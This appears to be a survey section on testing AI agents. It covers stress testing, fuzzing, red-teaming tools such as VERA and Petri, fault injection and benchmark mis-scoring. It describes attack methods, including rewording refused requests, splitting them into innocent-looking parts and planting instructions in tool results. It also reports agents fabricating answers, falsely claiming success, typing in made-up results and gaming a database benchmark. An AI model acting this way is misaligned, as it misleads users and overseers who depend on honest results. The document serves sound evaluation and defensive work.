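*Q* is the option's average total reward so far, *n* is the number of times the program has tried it, *N* is the number of times the program has reached this branch, and *c* sets the weight on exploring. Suppose *Q* is the share of conversations that failed and *c* is 1. The claim has produced four failures in ten tries, and a request written in Spanish has produced none in two. The claim scores 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90 and the Spanish request scores 0 + 1.11 = 1.11, so the program tries Spanish next, since two passes were not enough to rule it out.

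The program only has to set the simulator's random seed and doesn't need access to the internals of the system under test. It can return to an earlier state by replaying the same seeds. With a language model, a tester can return to an earlier point by resending the conversation so far, but must also restore the database. The model may still answer differently the second time, so a branch can score highly because of one unlucky response.

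Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions from a statistical model of radar data, and found near-collisions in 18. Random sampling with the same computing time found none. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, their search found near-collisions in 25. One of these came from a real design problem. Under rare circumstances, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and ACAS X told all three to climb at the same rate. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on a fix.

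A variant runs two systems side by side and rewards disturbances that make one fail and not the other. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 near-collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with its predecessor TCAS, and 39 that happened only with TCAS. The 28 came from only ten starting positions. Before updating its agent, an airline could use the same method to look for conversations that the new version handles badly and the old version handled well.

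### What makes a customer's message likely?

The probabilities are the hardest part to carry over to agents. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that the method requires accurate models of everyone in the scenario. Aviation has decades of radar tracks to build these models from, but even those are not enough. Lee and colleagues found some near-collisions in which a pilot suddenly swerved towards another aircraft. They judged these to be rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the earlier alerts that make real pilots careful.

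An airline could fit a model to its past conversations, but the probability of an exact message is nearly useless. Customers can claim in thousands of ways that they haven't flown, so each wording is very rare even if the claim is common. The 0.005 in the table is the probability of the claim in any wording. To estimate such a probability, somebody has to decide which features of a message matter and count them in the logs, so there is no estimate for a feature that nobody thought to count.

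Koren and colleagues look for the most likely failure because it shows the developer what to fix and because no other failure can be more likely. This caps the probability of each individual failure but not their total, so a thousand failing conversations with a probability of 0.0001 each would still add up to a failure rate of 10%. The cap also holds only if the search has found the true optimum, and they warn that the method can get stuck on a local one.

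In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied adaptive stress testing to language models. They trained one model to continue an ordinary Reddit conversation in a way that leads a second model to write something unsafe. The reward combines an unsafety score from Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies harmful text, with the log-probability of the continuation divided by its length. Without that division, longer messages would tend to score as less likely.

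Against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, their attacks succeeded about five times as often as earlier methods, with text about twice as likely. Training only to elicit unsafe output pushed the attacks towards improbable text, which is evidence that the likelihood term helped keep the text probable. But this likelihood measures how readily Llama itself would have written the continuation, and people may write such things much more or less often. The models in these experiments also had no tools. Adaptive stress testing of an agent would need an estimate of what its own users do, because they don't necessarily send a fluent message often.

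### Fuzzing

Fuzzing searches for failures without using probabilities. A fuzzer starts from a pool of valid inputs called seeds, changes one slightly, runs the program, and keeps the changed input if the program did something new. For ordinary software, "new" usually means a line or branch of code ran for the first time. Few of an agent's decisions appear as branches in its code, so fuzzers for agents need another definition of new behaviour.

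*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it for applications in which several agents work together. In one example, agents acting as a script writer, a voice actor and a graphic designer each do their part of a short video, then a director agent is supposed to assemble it and end the job. The application's settings forbid any agent from speaking twice in a row, so the director can't announce that the work is finished, and the agents keep talking.

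FLARE has a language model read the application's source code and prompts, then write a specification of what each agent should do and two lists for measuring coverage. The first list contains each agent's tasks and a few kinds of misbehaviour, such as three empty replies in a row. The second contains every legitimate order in which the agents can speak. FLARE then changes one agent's model or temperature, or the agents' initial order if the application allows it. If a run covers something new on either list, FLARE becomes more likely to pick that seed and that type of change again. Afterwards, one model compares the logs with the specification, and a second model reviews the first model's findings.

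FLARE's fuzzing step does not change the user's request, because a different request would need a different specification. The variety in requests comes from a starting set that a language model writes. The fuzzing therefore mostly explores how an application behaves when its configuration changes. If a failure appears only after FLARE has swapped an agent's model, it occurs in a configuration that the developer may never ship.

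Hui and colleagues ran FLARE on 16 open-source applications built with AutoGen, a Microsoft framework, each 80 to 550 lines long. It found 56 failures in the agents' behaviour and five crashes. Of the 56, 25 were badly executed tasks, such as when an agent told to analyse property in Rome analysed Milan instead. Another 16 involved tools, 11 were jobs that ended too early or too late, and four were agents speaking out of turn. Three existing fuzzers each found two to six crashes and no behavioural failures.

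Much of FLARE's advantage in that comparison probably comes from its checker rather than its search. The other fuzzers could recognise only crashes, so they would have missed an agent analysing the wrong city even if they had caused it. They also covered nearly as much of the agents' individual behaviour (90.1% for the best of them, against FLARE's 91.1%), though FLARE covered more of the speaking orders (96.9% against 87.4%). When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro inside FLARE, it found 67 behavioural failures instead of 56 while covering less of both. They attribute the increase to Gemini's better reading of the logs.

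*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares search strategies more cleanly. Its fuzzer, U-Fuzz, tests agents that store facts from earlier conversations and retrieve them later. Such an agent can store a correct fact and still fail to use it. For example, a customer's new address may be in memory, but the agent retrieves the old one because it matches the wording of the question better.

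U-Fuzz takes a copy of the memory and a question about it, then changes one of the two. It can reword the question, or ask about something else in memory or something that isn't there. It can also update or delete the fact the question asks about, or edit an unrelated one. Each change determines the expected result. For example, a reworded question should get the same answer, and a deleted fact should not reappear. U-Fuzz tries every applicable combination of question, type of change and target before it runs extra variants.

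U-Fuzz uses three signals to choose which tests to build on: whether a test retrieves memory entries that no earlier test retrieved, whether it retrieves a new combination of entries, and whether a rewording greatly changes the order in which entries come back. It never uses whether a test failed. This prevents mistakes in the checker from affecting the choice, but it also ignores the most direct evidence of a weak spot.

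Every strategy in the comparison started from the same seeds and had the same number of runs. The table shows results for two of the four memory systems on LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations, averaged over three repetitions of 8,000 runs.

| Search strategy | A-Mem: distinct failures | A-Mem: memory entries reached | Graphiti: distinct failures | Graphiti: memory entries reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
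| Random changes | 21.7 | 24% | 18.7 | 27% |
| A language model makes and selects the changes | 29.7 | 39% | 27.3 | 35% |
| A language model predicts which changes will cause failures | 35.7 | 38% | 23.3 | 34% |
| Keep tests that reach new memory entries | 31.3 | 54% | 30.3 | 47% |
| U-Fuzz | 73.3 | 55% | 62.0 | 46% |

U-Fuzz and the strategy that pursued only new memory entries reached almost the same share of Graphiti's memory, but U-Fuzz found twice as many failures. On A-Mem, the strategy that pursued new entries reached far more of the memory than the one that relied on a model's predictions, but found slightly fewer failures. Coverage has some value, since random changes reached the least memory and found the fewest failures. But retrieving an entry once shows only that the agent can reach it. It takes further tests of the same entry to show whether the agent retrieves it for a reworded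 question or after an update.

Many commercial agents hide what they retrieve. Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the memory systems with retrieval hidden, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. U-Fuzz searched for new kinds of response instead, and still found more failures than random changes or an unguided model did. But its results no longer showed whether an agent had retrieved the wrong fact or misused the right one, which the developer would want to know before trying to fix the failure.

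### Listing the possible workflows

A fuzzer generates inputs by varying its seeds, so it may never reach a kind of task that none of them resembles. SafeAudit, a system described in *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), lists the kinds of task first. A language model receives the descriptions of an agent's tools and lists sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger. For each sequence, it identifies where things could go wrong. For example, a search might return two matches and the agent might silently pick one, or the agent might act on a value that was correct three steps earlier but is now out of date.

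The model writes test cases only after this. It varies who the user is and how much they delegate, from someone in a hurry to someone who has told the agent not to ask for confirmation. Most of these users mean no harm. In one case, the user asks the agent to answer an email about an invoice and use the payment link in that email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from a different, forwarded email that may be fraudulent.

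To find what existing safety benchmarks miss, Chen and colleagues needed a way to recognise a new failure. They had a language model turn each benchmark case into a rule, starting with "MUST" or "MUST NOT", that would have prevented the failure. They reduced these rules to a compact set and added them to the agent's instructions one at a time. If the agent still behaved unsafely on a new test with all the rules in place, the test counted as uncovered. This avoids arguments about whether two failures are similar by checking whether the same instruction fixes both. The result depends on the agent, because a stronger model may follow the intent of a rule when a weaker one follows only its wording.

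SafeAudit generated 500 cases for each of 12 environments from three benchmarks, with 20 cases for each of 25 patterns. Chen and colleagues compared it with asking a model directly for unsafe cases and with SIRAJ, an earlier method that starts from categories of risk. Across three small models, SafeAudit had the highest uncovered rate in 31 of 36 comparisons, and SIRAJ had the highest in the other five. In a health environment with GPT-4o-mini, 69.6% of SafeAudit's cases remained unsafe, compared with 21.8% of SIRAJ's and 20.2% of those from direct prompting. In a general utilities environment with Llama 3.1 8B, SIRAJ's rate was higher than SafeAudit's, at 50.0% compared with 34.6%.

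Those models are old and weak. In a separate test on five environments, GPT-5 was still unsafe on 6.6% to 13.4% of SafeAudit's cases. The rates also depend on the model that judges safety. In an email environment, replacing the judge lowered SafeAudit's rate from 56.4% to 45.8% and raised the baseline's from 31.8% to 33.6%. SafeAudit's rate was still higher, but the gap halved.

SafeAudit does not use its results to decide what to test next. It tests each pattern with twenty cases, even if the agent fails all twenty for one pattern and none for another. Chen and colleagues suggest adding feedback so that more cases go to the patterns that expose more failures.

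### Testing by another model

A prepared test also goes wrong when the agent does something the test's writer didn't expect, such as asking a question the script doesn't answer. A second language model can respond instead and keep the conversation going. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents VERA, a system that uses a second model in this way to provoke harmful behaviour.

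VERA first used a model to extract 124 kinds of harm, 77 methods of attack and 30 environments, such as email or banking, from about 800 research papers. It combined these into 39,078 possible goals and kept 1,600 as test cases. Each case has a goal (such as exposing the passwords in a code repository), a script that sets up the starting situation, and a program that checks afterwards whether the harm occurred.

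A control model then talks to the agent for up to ten turns. After each turn it receives the agent's reply, a log of the tool calls, and any changes to the files or accounts involved. It usually opens with a legitimate task. If the agent refuses a later request, the control model rewords it or breaks it into innocent-looking parts. In a second setting it can also tamper with what the tools return, for example by adding an instruction to a search result. (Making tools fail without any malice, known as fault injection, is a separate kind of test.)

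Feng and colleagues tested four agent frameworks: OpenClaw, Hermes, Codex and Claude Code. The attacks succeeded in 90.6% of runs through messages alone and in 93.9% when the control model could also tamper with tool results. For Claude Code, the success rate instead fell from 95.2% to 93.1%. Like the results of any steered search, these rates don't measure how often the agents fail for ordinary customers.

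Feng and colleagues also report that the same agents completed only 70.5% of legitimate tasks, and they credit the 20-point difference from the attack success rate to the control model's ability to adapt. The difference isn't evidence of this, because a legitimate run succeeds if the agent gets a whole task right, while an attack succeeds if one harmful thing happens. The two rates would therefore differ even if the control model never adapted. Measuring the effect of adaptation would require comparing these attacks with the same attacks run from a fixed script.

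*CART* (2026) comes closer to that comparison and gives better evidence that adapting helps. Its tester starts broadly, follows up weaknesses as they appear, and varies its later attempts to avoid repeating one wording. For every model with a baseline available, the tester found more failures than replaying a fixed set of starting prompts did, and the difference was clearest for agents.

Anthropic's open-source tool Petri applies the same idea to misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, and an auditor model plays the user and invents the results of the agent's tool calls. A judge model then scores the transcript. VERA instead runs real mail and payment software in a sandbox, which takes more work to set up but gives its checking program real results to inspect. An invented inbox may also look less convincing to the agent being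 tested.

All these testers are general-purpose models following instructions. A developer can instead train a model to write tests, using reinforcement learning that rewards it whenever the target fails. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained this way usually finds a small number of tests that work and covers little else, because the hundredth copy of a successful trick gets the same reward as the first. Adding a reward for curiosity widened coverage, and the tests were at least as effective. They drew toxic replies from a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained heavily to avoid such replies.

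*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate add-on to a language model for each style of attack, such as manipulation or slang. During a test, a bandit algorithm chooses among these add-ons, favouring those that have worked but occasionally trying the others, much like the formula in the tree search above. With ten attempts per request, Red-Bandit succeeded more often than earlier methods. The developer can also see from the algorithm's choices which styles a particular model is weak against.

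Both experiments, like the work of Hardy and colleagues, tested a model's replies to prompts rather than an agent's actions with tools. This kind of training takes more time and computation with agents. A reply to one prompt takes seconds to produce and score, while the median VERA run used 155,000 input tokens and 11 tool calls, and the tester gets feedback on whether it succeeded only at the end.

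### When to stop

When a search has found no new failures for a while, there may be none left, or the search may have missed them. Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 two-aircraft encounters, and they could not tell whether none was possible from those starting positions or whether the search had missed one. In practice, the budget usually determines when a search stops.

| Method | What it varies | What guides the next test | When it stops |
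|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | Disturbances in the surroundings | Likelihood and closeness to failure | After a fixed number of simulations |
| FLARE | One agent's model or temperature; the agents' order | New tasks or speaking orders | At a time limit |
| U-Fuzz | The question or the stored memory | New patterns of retrieval | After a fixed number of runs |
| SafeAudit | Sequences of tool calls; the user's situation | Nothing | After a fixed number of cases |
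| VERA | Messages and, in one setting, tool results | The agent's replies and actions | After ten turns, on success, or when progress looks unlikely |

Huo and colleagues describe what practitioners do without an accepted standard. Some test the edge cases they can think of, some group real queries into clusters and test each cluster, and some agree on an acceptable failure rate. These practices are sensible, but teams can't use them to compare how thoroughly they have tested. Huo and colleagues want measures based on behaviour, such as the share of possible tool sequences that the tests have run.

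FLARE has measures of that kind, and its results suggest that reaching 100% isn't a good reason to stop testing. In an application that designs research workflows, FLARE covered every line and branch of the code, every listed task and every speaking order, and found five behavioural failures and a crash. A developer who reached the same coverage with a weaker checker could have missed all six. In an application that writes games, FLARE again reached 100% on all four measures but found nothing, while two of the older fuzzers found crashes. Part of the difficulty is that a language model wrote the lists, and any behaviour it left out doesn't lower the score.

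U-Fuzz's list of combinations has the same limit. Completing the list guarantees that every listed change has been tested at least once, but the list covers only the types of change its designers thought of, and each round of testing can add new entries.

Another possible rule is to stop when the results level off. Chen and colleagues find that SafeAudit's uncovered rate rises as they add cases and then flattens, and they interpret this as gradually approaching fuller coverage. That reading seems mistaken to the extent that it rests on the rate, which is the share of all cases that remain unsafe. If the rate flattens at 50%, half of each new batch is still failing, so the flattening is not a good reason to stop. The rule should instead track the number of different failures, which requires somebody to decide which failures count as different.

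A search that stops finding new distinct failures may only have exhausted one kind of variation. When Meng and colleagues let U-Fuzz change only the questions, it found failures quickly, but the count then levelled off. When it changed only the memory, it started more slowly but kept finding failures that changing the questions could not reach.

When tests are sampled at random, the Good–Turing estimate gives the approximate chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 2,000 random conversations have turned up six kinds of failure that occurred only once, the chance is about 0.3%. The estimate assumes that every test comes from the same distribution, and guided search violates that assumption by design.

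A developer can still combine the two approaches by running a guided search until it finds few new failures, changing what it varies and running it again, then drawing a separate random sample to estimate how often new failures still appear. Unless the sample is very large, it will provide little information about very rare failures.

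## How do agents behave when their tools return errors or bad data?

Most of the searches above change what the customer writes or how the agent is set up, and leave the tools working. In deployment, tools time out, refuse access and return incomplete records. Fault injection causes such failures on purpose to see how the agent responds. The agent may work around the problem and finish the task correctly. If it doesn't, it may fail loudly, reporting that it could not get what it needed so that somebody can step in, or silently, presenting a wrong result as if nothing had gone wrong.

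### How to inject a fault

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a workbench that changes one tool result and keeps the rest of the run the same. The developer first runs the agent on a task with its real tools, and AgentCheck stores every response. The developer then picks a fault and one call to apply it to, such as the first flown-status lookup, and the agent starts the task again. AgentCheck returns a timeout, a denial, a stale value or some other faulty result for the chosen call, and the stored response for every other call that matches one from the first run. Any call the agent didn't make in the first run goes to the real tool, so the tools should be read-only or sandboxed. The developer compares the two runs from the altered response onwards.

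A single normal run is not enough to tell whether a tool fault changed the outcome of an agent's run. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) ran six models on 24 tasks and compared the state of the simulated environment at the end of each run. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A run with a timeout matched a normal run 59.6% of the time. A developer with only one normal run for comparison would see about 40% of the timeout runs end differently and blame the timeout, though nearly all of that difference is ordinary variation. Of the four faults tested, only the loss of a tool clearly changed the outcome, with 39.9% of runs matching a normal one.

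### Partial data is worse than a refusal

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four models on 30 tasks involving real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each task could be solved another way if the first route failed. They injected nine types of fault, for a total of 2,100 runs, and had another model grade each final answer against the known correct one.

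Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in 18.9% of runs, and DeepSeek-V4 in 67.6%. DeepSeek-V4 also asserted a wrong answer least often, in 5.5% of runs, compared with 19% to 26% for the other three models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct in 62.9% of runs, almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but asserted a wrong answer more than three times as often.

| Fault | If the agent retries | Correct | Wrong answer stated as fact | Reported failure or gave no result |
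|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated result | Truncated again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Malformed again | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Fails again | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Fails again | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Script error | Fails again | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
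| Not found | Fails again | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Truncated results caused the most wrong answers for every model. In one task the correct revenue was $48,750, but the agent had received only half the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the full total. Kaynar and colleagues call any such answer a fabrication, whether the agent invented the number or correctly added up incomplete data. The 38.3% rate is probably an underestimate for data that is really incomplete, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, it changed nothing, for example when the result had only one row.

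A further experiment kept the task and the faulty call the same and changed only what the call returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they got partial data, 19.8% when they got a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when they got an explicit denial. This is good evidence that the content of the response affects how often agents fabricate, although Llama 3.1 8B fabricated almost as often after a denial (33%) as after partial data (37%).

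Kaynar and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts bad data without retrying or mentioning a problem and bases its answer on it. Agents that retried a failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried at most once, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that agents make up answers after a string of failed retries. But that comparison counts only retries of calls that visibly failed. Truncated results arrive without an error, so runs with them fall into the low-retry group automatically. Stronger evidence for silent ingestion is that agents repeated a truncated or malformed call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps.

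Kraishan's results fit this account. Agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of runs where the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% of runs where it returned a wrong value in the right format. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded, so the 58.8% overstates how often they noticed the wrong value.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But Kraishan found that reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. Part of that gap may come from measuring only what the agent wrote, since a model that detected a fault but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it.

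Most of these models are small or old. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger ones on 400 tasks with simulated tools, and gave every model the same faulty response in each task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks without faults, 49% when one call returned an error that a retry would clear, and 5.75% when one call returned a wrong value instead. A prompt that warned of tool failures and described how to recover raised its completion rate to 75.5% with the error and 27.75% with the wrong value. The same prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate with one wrong value from 6.75% to 43.25%.

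Warnings do not always help. In Kraishan's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 did not notice more faults when instructed to check every result. In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, an instruction never to make up data lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% but did not help when results were truncated. An agent that doesn't know rows are missing can follow that instruction and still give a wrong total.

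### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor run by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In an early version, the monitor only judged whether the final answer was made up. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct, so it was little better than chance at identifying wrong answers.

The final version of the monitor runs most of its checks in code. It extracts the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tools' results. If the answer is a sum, count or average, it recomputes the figure from the rows the agent received. A language model checks only whether the agent answered a different question from the one the user asked. When a check fails, the monitor sends the agent a note on what to correct, and the agent may resubmit once. The monitor also tracks the run and can send advice at each step once a tool has returned an error.

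With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. It helped least with truncated data, where fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data, the monitor never acted, because no tool had returned an error and the answer matched the rows the agent had received. Catching these failures requires checking that the data is complete, because comparing the answer with the data does not reveal missing rows.

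### A partial record at the airline

Suppose RES123 is a return trip and the passenger has already taken the outbound flight, so the agent should refuse to cancel. In this example, the flown-status tool also lists the flights it has checked. The injected fault removes the outbound flight from the record, so the tool lists only the return flight and returns "true". The agent's earlier lookup of the reservation showed two flights, so it could notice that one is missing.

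| Outcome | What the agent does next | Booking at the end | What it tells the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent failure | Cancels RES123 | Cancelled | The cancellation is complete |
| Loud failure | Hands the case to a person | Active | It could not confirm the status of the outbound flight |
| Correct recovery | Sees that a flight is missing, repeats the lookup and gets both | Active | It cannot cancel, because the passenger has taken the outbound flight |

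A checker that looks only at the database can't distinguish the loud failure from the correct recovery, because the booking is active in both. The cancellation rule doesn't catch the silent failure, because the agent did get "true" before cancelling. The checker also needs the altered response, the complete record that the fault hid, the agent's later calls, and the agent's message to the customer.

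An agent's closing message is poor evidence that it completed the task. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 trajectories from τ²-bench. In the domains where only the agent could change the database, 45% to 48% of failed runs ended with the agent claiming success. Language models that judged the transcripts were bad at spotting these cases and tended to take confident closing language as a sign of success. The best judge scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

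The missing data must also change the right answer. If the passenger had not taken the outbound flight, cancelling would have been correct, and an agent that had not noticed the missing data would pass the test. The checker should also exclude runs in which the agent never made the faulty call, as happened in 118 of the 2,100 runs by Kaynar and colleagues. In production, the airline could catch this particular fault with a tool contract requiring the flown-status result to list as many flights as the reservation.

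*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) found partial tool responses almost harmless, which may be because its checker is a program that inspects the final state of the database. The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It repeats each task, rewords the request and makes tools fail, separately and together. Over 1,280 runs with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, rewording did more harm than most tool faults. Gemini's pass rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with heavier rewording. When tools also failed, Gemini passed 84.0% of tasks on both of two attempts.

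In a separate test of individual faults, agents passed 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses and 93.75% with rate limits (requests refused because there were too many). Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but each figure comes from 80 runs, so the best and worst results differ by only four runs. The partial-response figure also counts runs as passes if the agent changed the database correctly but told the user something wrong.

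### Retesting a fix

After changing the agent, the developer should rerun it against the same fault. Suppose the flown-status tool returns a partial record at random in a fifth of calls, and the agent never notices that the record is incomplete. Even if the change did nothing, a single rerun has an 80% chance of passing, because the fault probably won't occur. If it does, a different partial record might be easier to notice.

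AgentCheck repeats the chosen fault at the same call. In one example, a call to check the timing of a scheduled job timed out, and the agent reported that the schedule was valid even though it had received no answer. After the developer added a retry, the same timeout occurred, but the retry got the real answer and the agent reported it correctly.

Mazumder and Lia tested five agent configurations on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. The best, using DeepSeek, passed 105, and the worst, using Llama 3.3 70B, passed 77. All five were weakest on stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data, where DeepSeek passed 29 of 40 scenarios and Llama passed 13. When asked for India's current population, three of the five presented the 2011 census figure from the altered tool result as current.

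They then tried several fixes on the Llama agent. The table shows how many of ten scenarios it passed.

| Fault | No fix | Retry | Format handling | Filter for malicious instructions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Permission denied | 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Stale data | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Empty result | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |

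AgentCheck alters only the chosen call, so a second attempt gets the normal response. This nearly guarantees the result that retrying appears to fix the first three faults completely. A normal response on retry is realistic for a brief timeout, but a real permission denial usually lasts until someone grants access. In the experiments of Kaynar and colleagues, permission denials never cleared on retry.

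Some of the other differences are probably noise. The filter for malicious instructions has no obvious bearing on server errors, yet the agent passed ten server-error scenarios with it and five without it. In the main comparison, the same Llama agent with no fix passed eight. The agent's behavior still varies randomly when the fault is held constant, so the developer should rerun both versions several times. AgentCheck reports "fix_confirmed" when the checks that failed now pass in one scenario, and Mazumder and Lia warn that this does not certify general robustness. The developer should also test a fix for the airline agent on other partial records, such as one that omits the return flight.

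### Do injected faults match real ones?

Fault injection measures how an agent behaves once a fault has occurred. To estimate how often customers will suffer silent failures from tool faults, the developer also needs to know how often each fault occurs. If at most one fault affects a conversation, the rate is

$$P_{\text{silent}}=\sum_f q_f\,s_f$$

where *q_f* is the share of conversations with fault *f*, and *s_f* is the chance of a silent failure when it occurs. Suppose faults affect 2% of an agent's conversations, and it fabricates as often as the agents in the first table. If every fault is a permission denial, about 0.3% of conversations end in a silent failure. If every fault is a truncated result, about 0.8% do. The overall fabrication rate of 17.3% likewise depends on how many runs of each fault the experiment included.

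Most experimenters choose the mix of faults by hand. In Gupta's main setting, half the faults are timeouts and rate limits. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) instead bases its mix on 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects. These projects provide tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of the reported faults the paper used, about 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed output, and 10% were delays or missing responses. About 91% lasted until someone fixed the cause.

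Under this mix, the average task score of agents using two open-weight models fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Much of that fall may come from the faults being permanent, since some tasks cannot be finished if a tool never works. People report faults that they notice and can reproduce, so the threads probably understate brief outages and silently wrong values. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call their mix a stress profile and do not claim that it shows how often these faults occur in operation. The mix also leaves out truncation.

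Production records can also miss failures that produce no error code. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which used monitoring data from more than a thousand customers, counted the errors returned by calls to language models, not tools. In February 2026, 5% of calls returned an error, and 60% of those errors were rate limits. In March, 2% returned an error, and almost a third of those were rate limits. The share of calls that hit a rate limit thus fell from about 3% to under 1% in a month, so a mix of errors taken from one month's records may soon be out of date.

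The range of faults is also wider than any of these experiments covers. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) identifies 73 types from 833 reports, while the experiments above inject between four and twelve. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent deliberately malformed requests to commercial services from 27 vendors. One people-search service ignored a malformed company-size filter and reported success. It returned 28,417 vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees when the range was written "51,200", but 160,884 when it was written "51-200", exactly as many as with no size filter.

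When services described the accepted values only in prose, 44 of 61 malformed requests failed silently, compared with none of 111 when services listed the values in a form that software could check. The services were not a random sample, and Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach the services. A simulated tool built from the documentation would probably not reproduce this fault, because the documentation does not say that the service ignores malformed filters. A developer can test the real service for the fault by sending the same query with and without the filter and comparing the results.

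## How can a real, recurring failure be told from a faulty test?

An agent may fail a test only because the task is impossible, the test environment is broken, or the checker rejects a correct result. It can also pass by satisfying the checker without doing the task.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five public benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models labelled every run, and people settled the cases where the models disagreed. The agent had in fact failed in 122 runs. In 16 it had done the task but the checker rejected the result, in seven the task was broken, and in five the record didn't contain enough information to tell. One impossible task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. In another run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations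 and the checker marked the answer wrong.

As agents improve, false failures should make up a larger share of the failures recorded. Suppose a checker rejects every incorrect run and 3% of correct ones. If the agent is right half the time, about 3% of its recorded failures are the checker's mistakes, and that share rises to about 36% if the agent is right 95% of the time.

### Passing without doing the task

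Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so their audit can't show how many passes were wrong. An agent can wrongly pass some tests by doing nothing. In many of τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent should refuse the request and leave the database unchanged, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a more elaborate shortcut by an agent that had to reproduce a paper's results by running its code. When the script failed, the agent edited the file and typed in made-up values.

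*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a subtler example from a conference talk by Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster and passed every test, but the database had stopped storing the data.

Stoica and his colleagues first described the case in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026). In their system, agents write a database from scratch and improve it over many rounds of testing. After about 12 rounds without progress, the database's speed jumped sixfold. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that should have looked up stored values. The benchmark computed each test value from its key and a short seed, so the agent's database stored only the 16-byte seed and recomputed the value on every read. It passed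 the correctness check because the bytes it returned were always correct.

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use this case to distinguish three ways a passing test can mislead. A requirement gap is a difference between what people want and what they wrote down. A model gap is a difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in use ("model" here means a picture of the environment, not a language model). An evaluation gap arises when the checker accepts something that breaks the written requirements under the assumed conditions. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap but not the other two.

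| Gap | Example with the airline agent | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The policy doesn't forbid upgrading a ticket just to make it changeable | Rewrite the policy and check for the new rule |
| Model | The simulated flown-status tool never returns a partial record | Make the test conditions more realistic |
| Evaluation | The checker compares final databases and misses a skipped check | Fix the agent and add the missing check |

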